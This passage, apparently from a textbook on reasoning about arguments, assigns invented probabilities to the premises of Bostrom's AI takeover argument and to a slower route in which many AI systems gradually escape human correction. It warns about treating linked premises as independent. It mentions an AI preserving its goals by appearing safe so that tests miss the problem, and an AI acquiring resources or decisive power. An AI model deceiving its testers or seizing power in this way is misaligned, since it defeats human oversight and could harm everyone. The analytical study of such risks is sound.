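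This argument needs all six of its premises, so it is less likely to work than its least likely premise is to be true. The probability that all six are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second if the first is true, and so on. The figures below are invented. "Fast" means within a few years.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
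|---|---|---|
| Machines can far exceed human ability | 95% | 95% |
| The change is fast | 40% | 38% |
| Intelligence does not guarantee good goals | 90% | 34% |
| The machine's goals make survival and resources useful | 70% | 24% |
| Its designers fail to make it safe, and tests miss this | 60% | 14% |
| A leading system gains decisive power | 60% | 9% |

Each premise except fast change is more likely than not, but the whole argument has only about a 9 per cent chance of working. This is well below the 30 per cent starting probability for S in the model of a fallible checker, because the table requires every part of Bostrom's story to be right.

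Critics can easily push the result too low by estimating each premise on its own. Suppose a leading system has a 60 per cent chance of gaining decisive power if the change is fast, but only 10 per cent if it is slow. Someone who ignores the connection would average the two cases:

0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.30

The last row already assumes fast change, so lowering its figure from 60 to 30 per cent to allow for slow change would count the doubt about speed twice, and would halve the final figure to about 4 per cent. The premises about goals and testing are also linked, since a machine with a reason to preserve its goals also has a reason to look safe. People can make almost any conclusion seem improbable by dividing the case for it into many steps and treating them as independent, since even twelve steps at 80 per cent each give only 7 per cent.

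Because the premises are linked, one good objection can also weaken several of them at once. If Thorstad is right about growth, fast change becomes unlikely, and so does a leader that nobody can catch.

The opposite mistake is to treat the failure of Bostrom's argument as the failure of H. Suppose the change is slow, but many AI systems gradually take over so much of the economy and government that people can no longer correct them. This route needs neither an explosion nor a singleton. Keep the same figures for ability, goals and the usefulness of resources, and lower the chance that designers fail to 40 per cent, because they have more time. If the systems then escape human control in one case out of four, the probability of this route is

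0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.036

or about 4 per cent. The two routes cannot both happen, since one needs fast change and the other slow, so together they come to about 12 per cent.

If Thorstad persuades you that the chance of fast change is only 10 per cent, the probability of Bostrom's route falls from 8.6 to 2.2 per cent. But the probability of the slow route rises from 3.6 to 5.4 per cent, because slow change is now more likely. The total therefore falls only from 12.2 to 7.5 per cent. The new total is about the same as the average chance of existential catastrophe that AI scientists gave in the survey Muehlhauser described.
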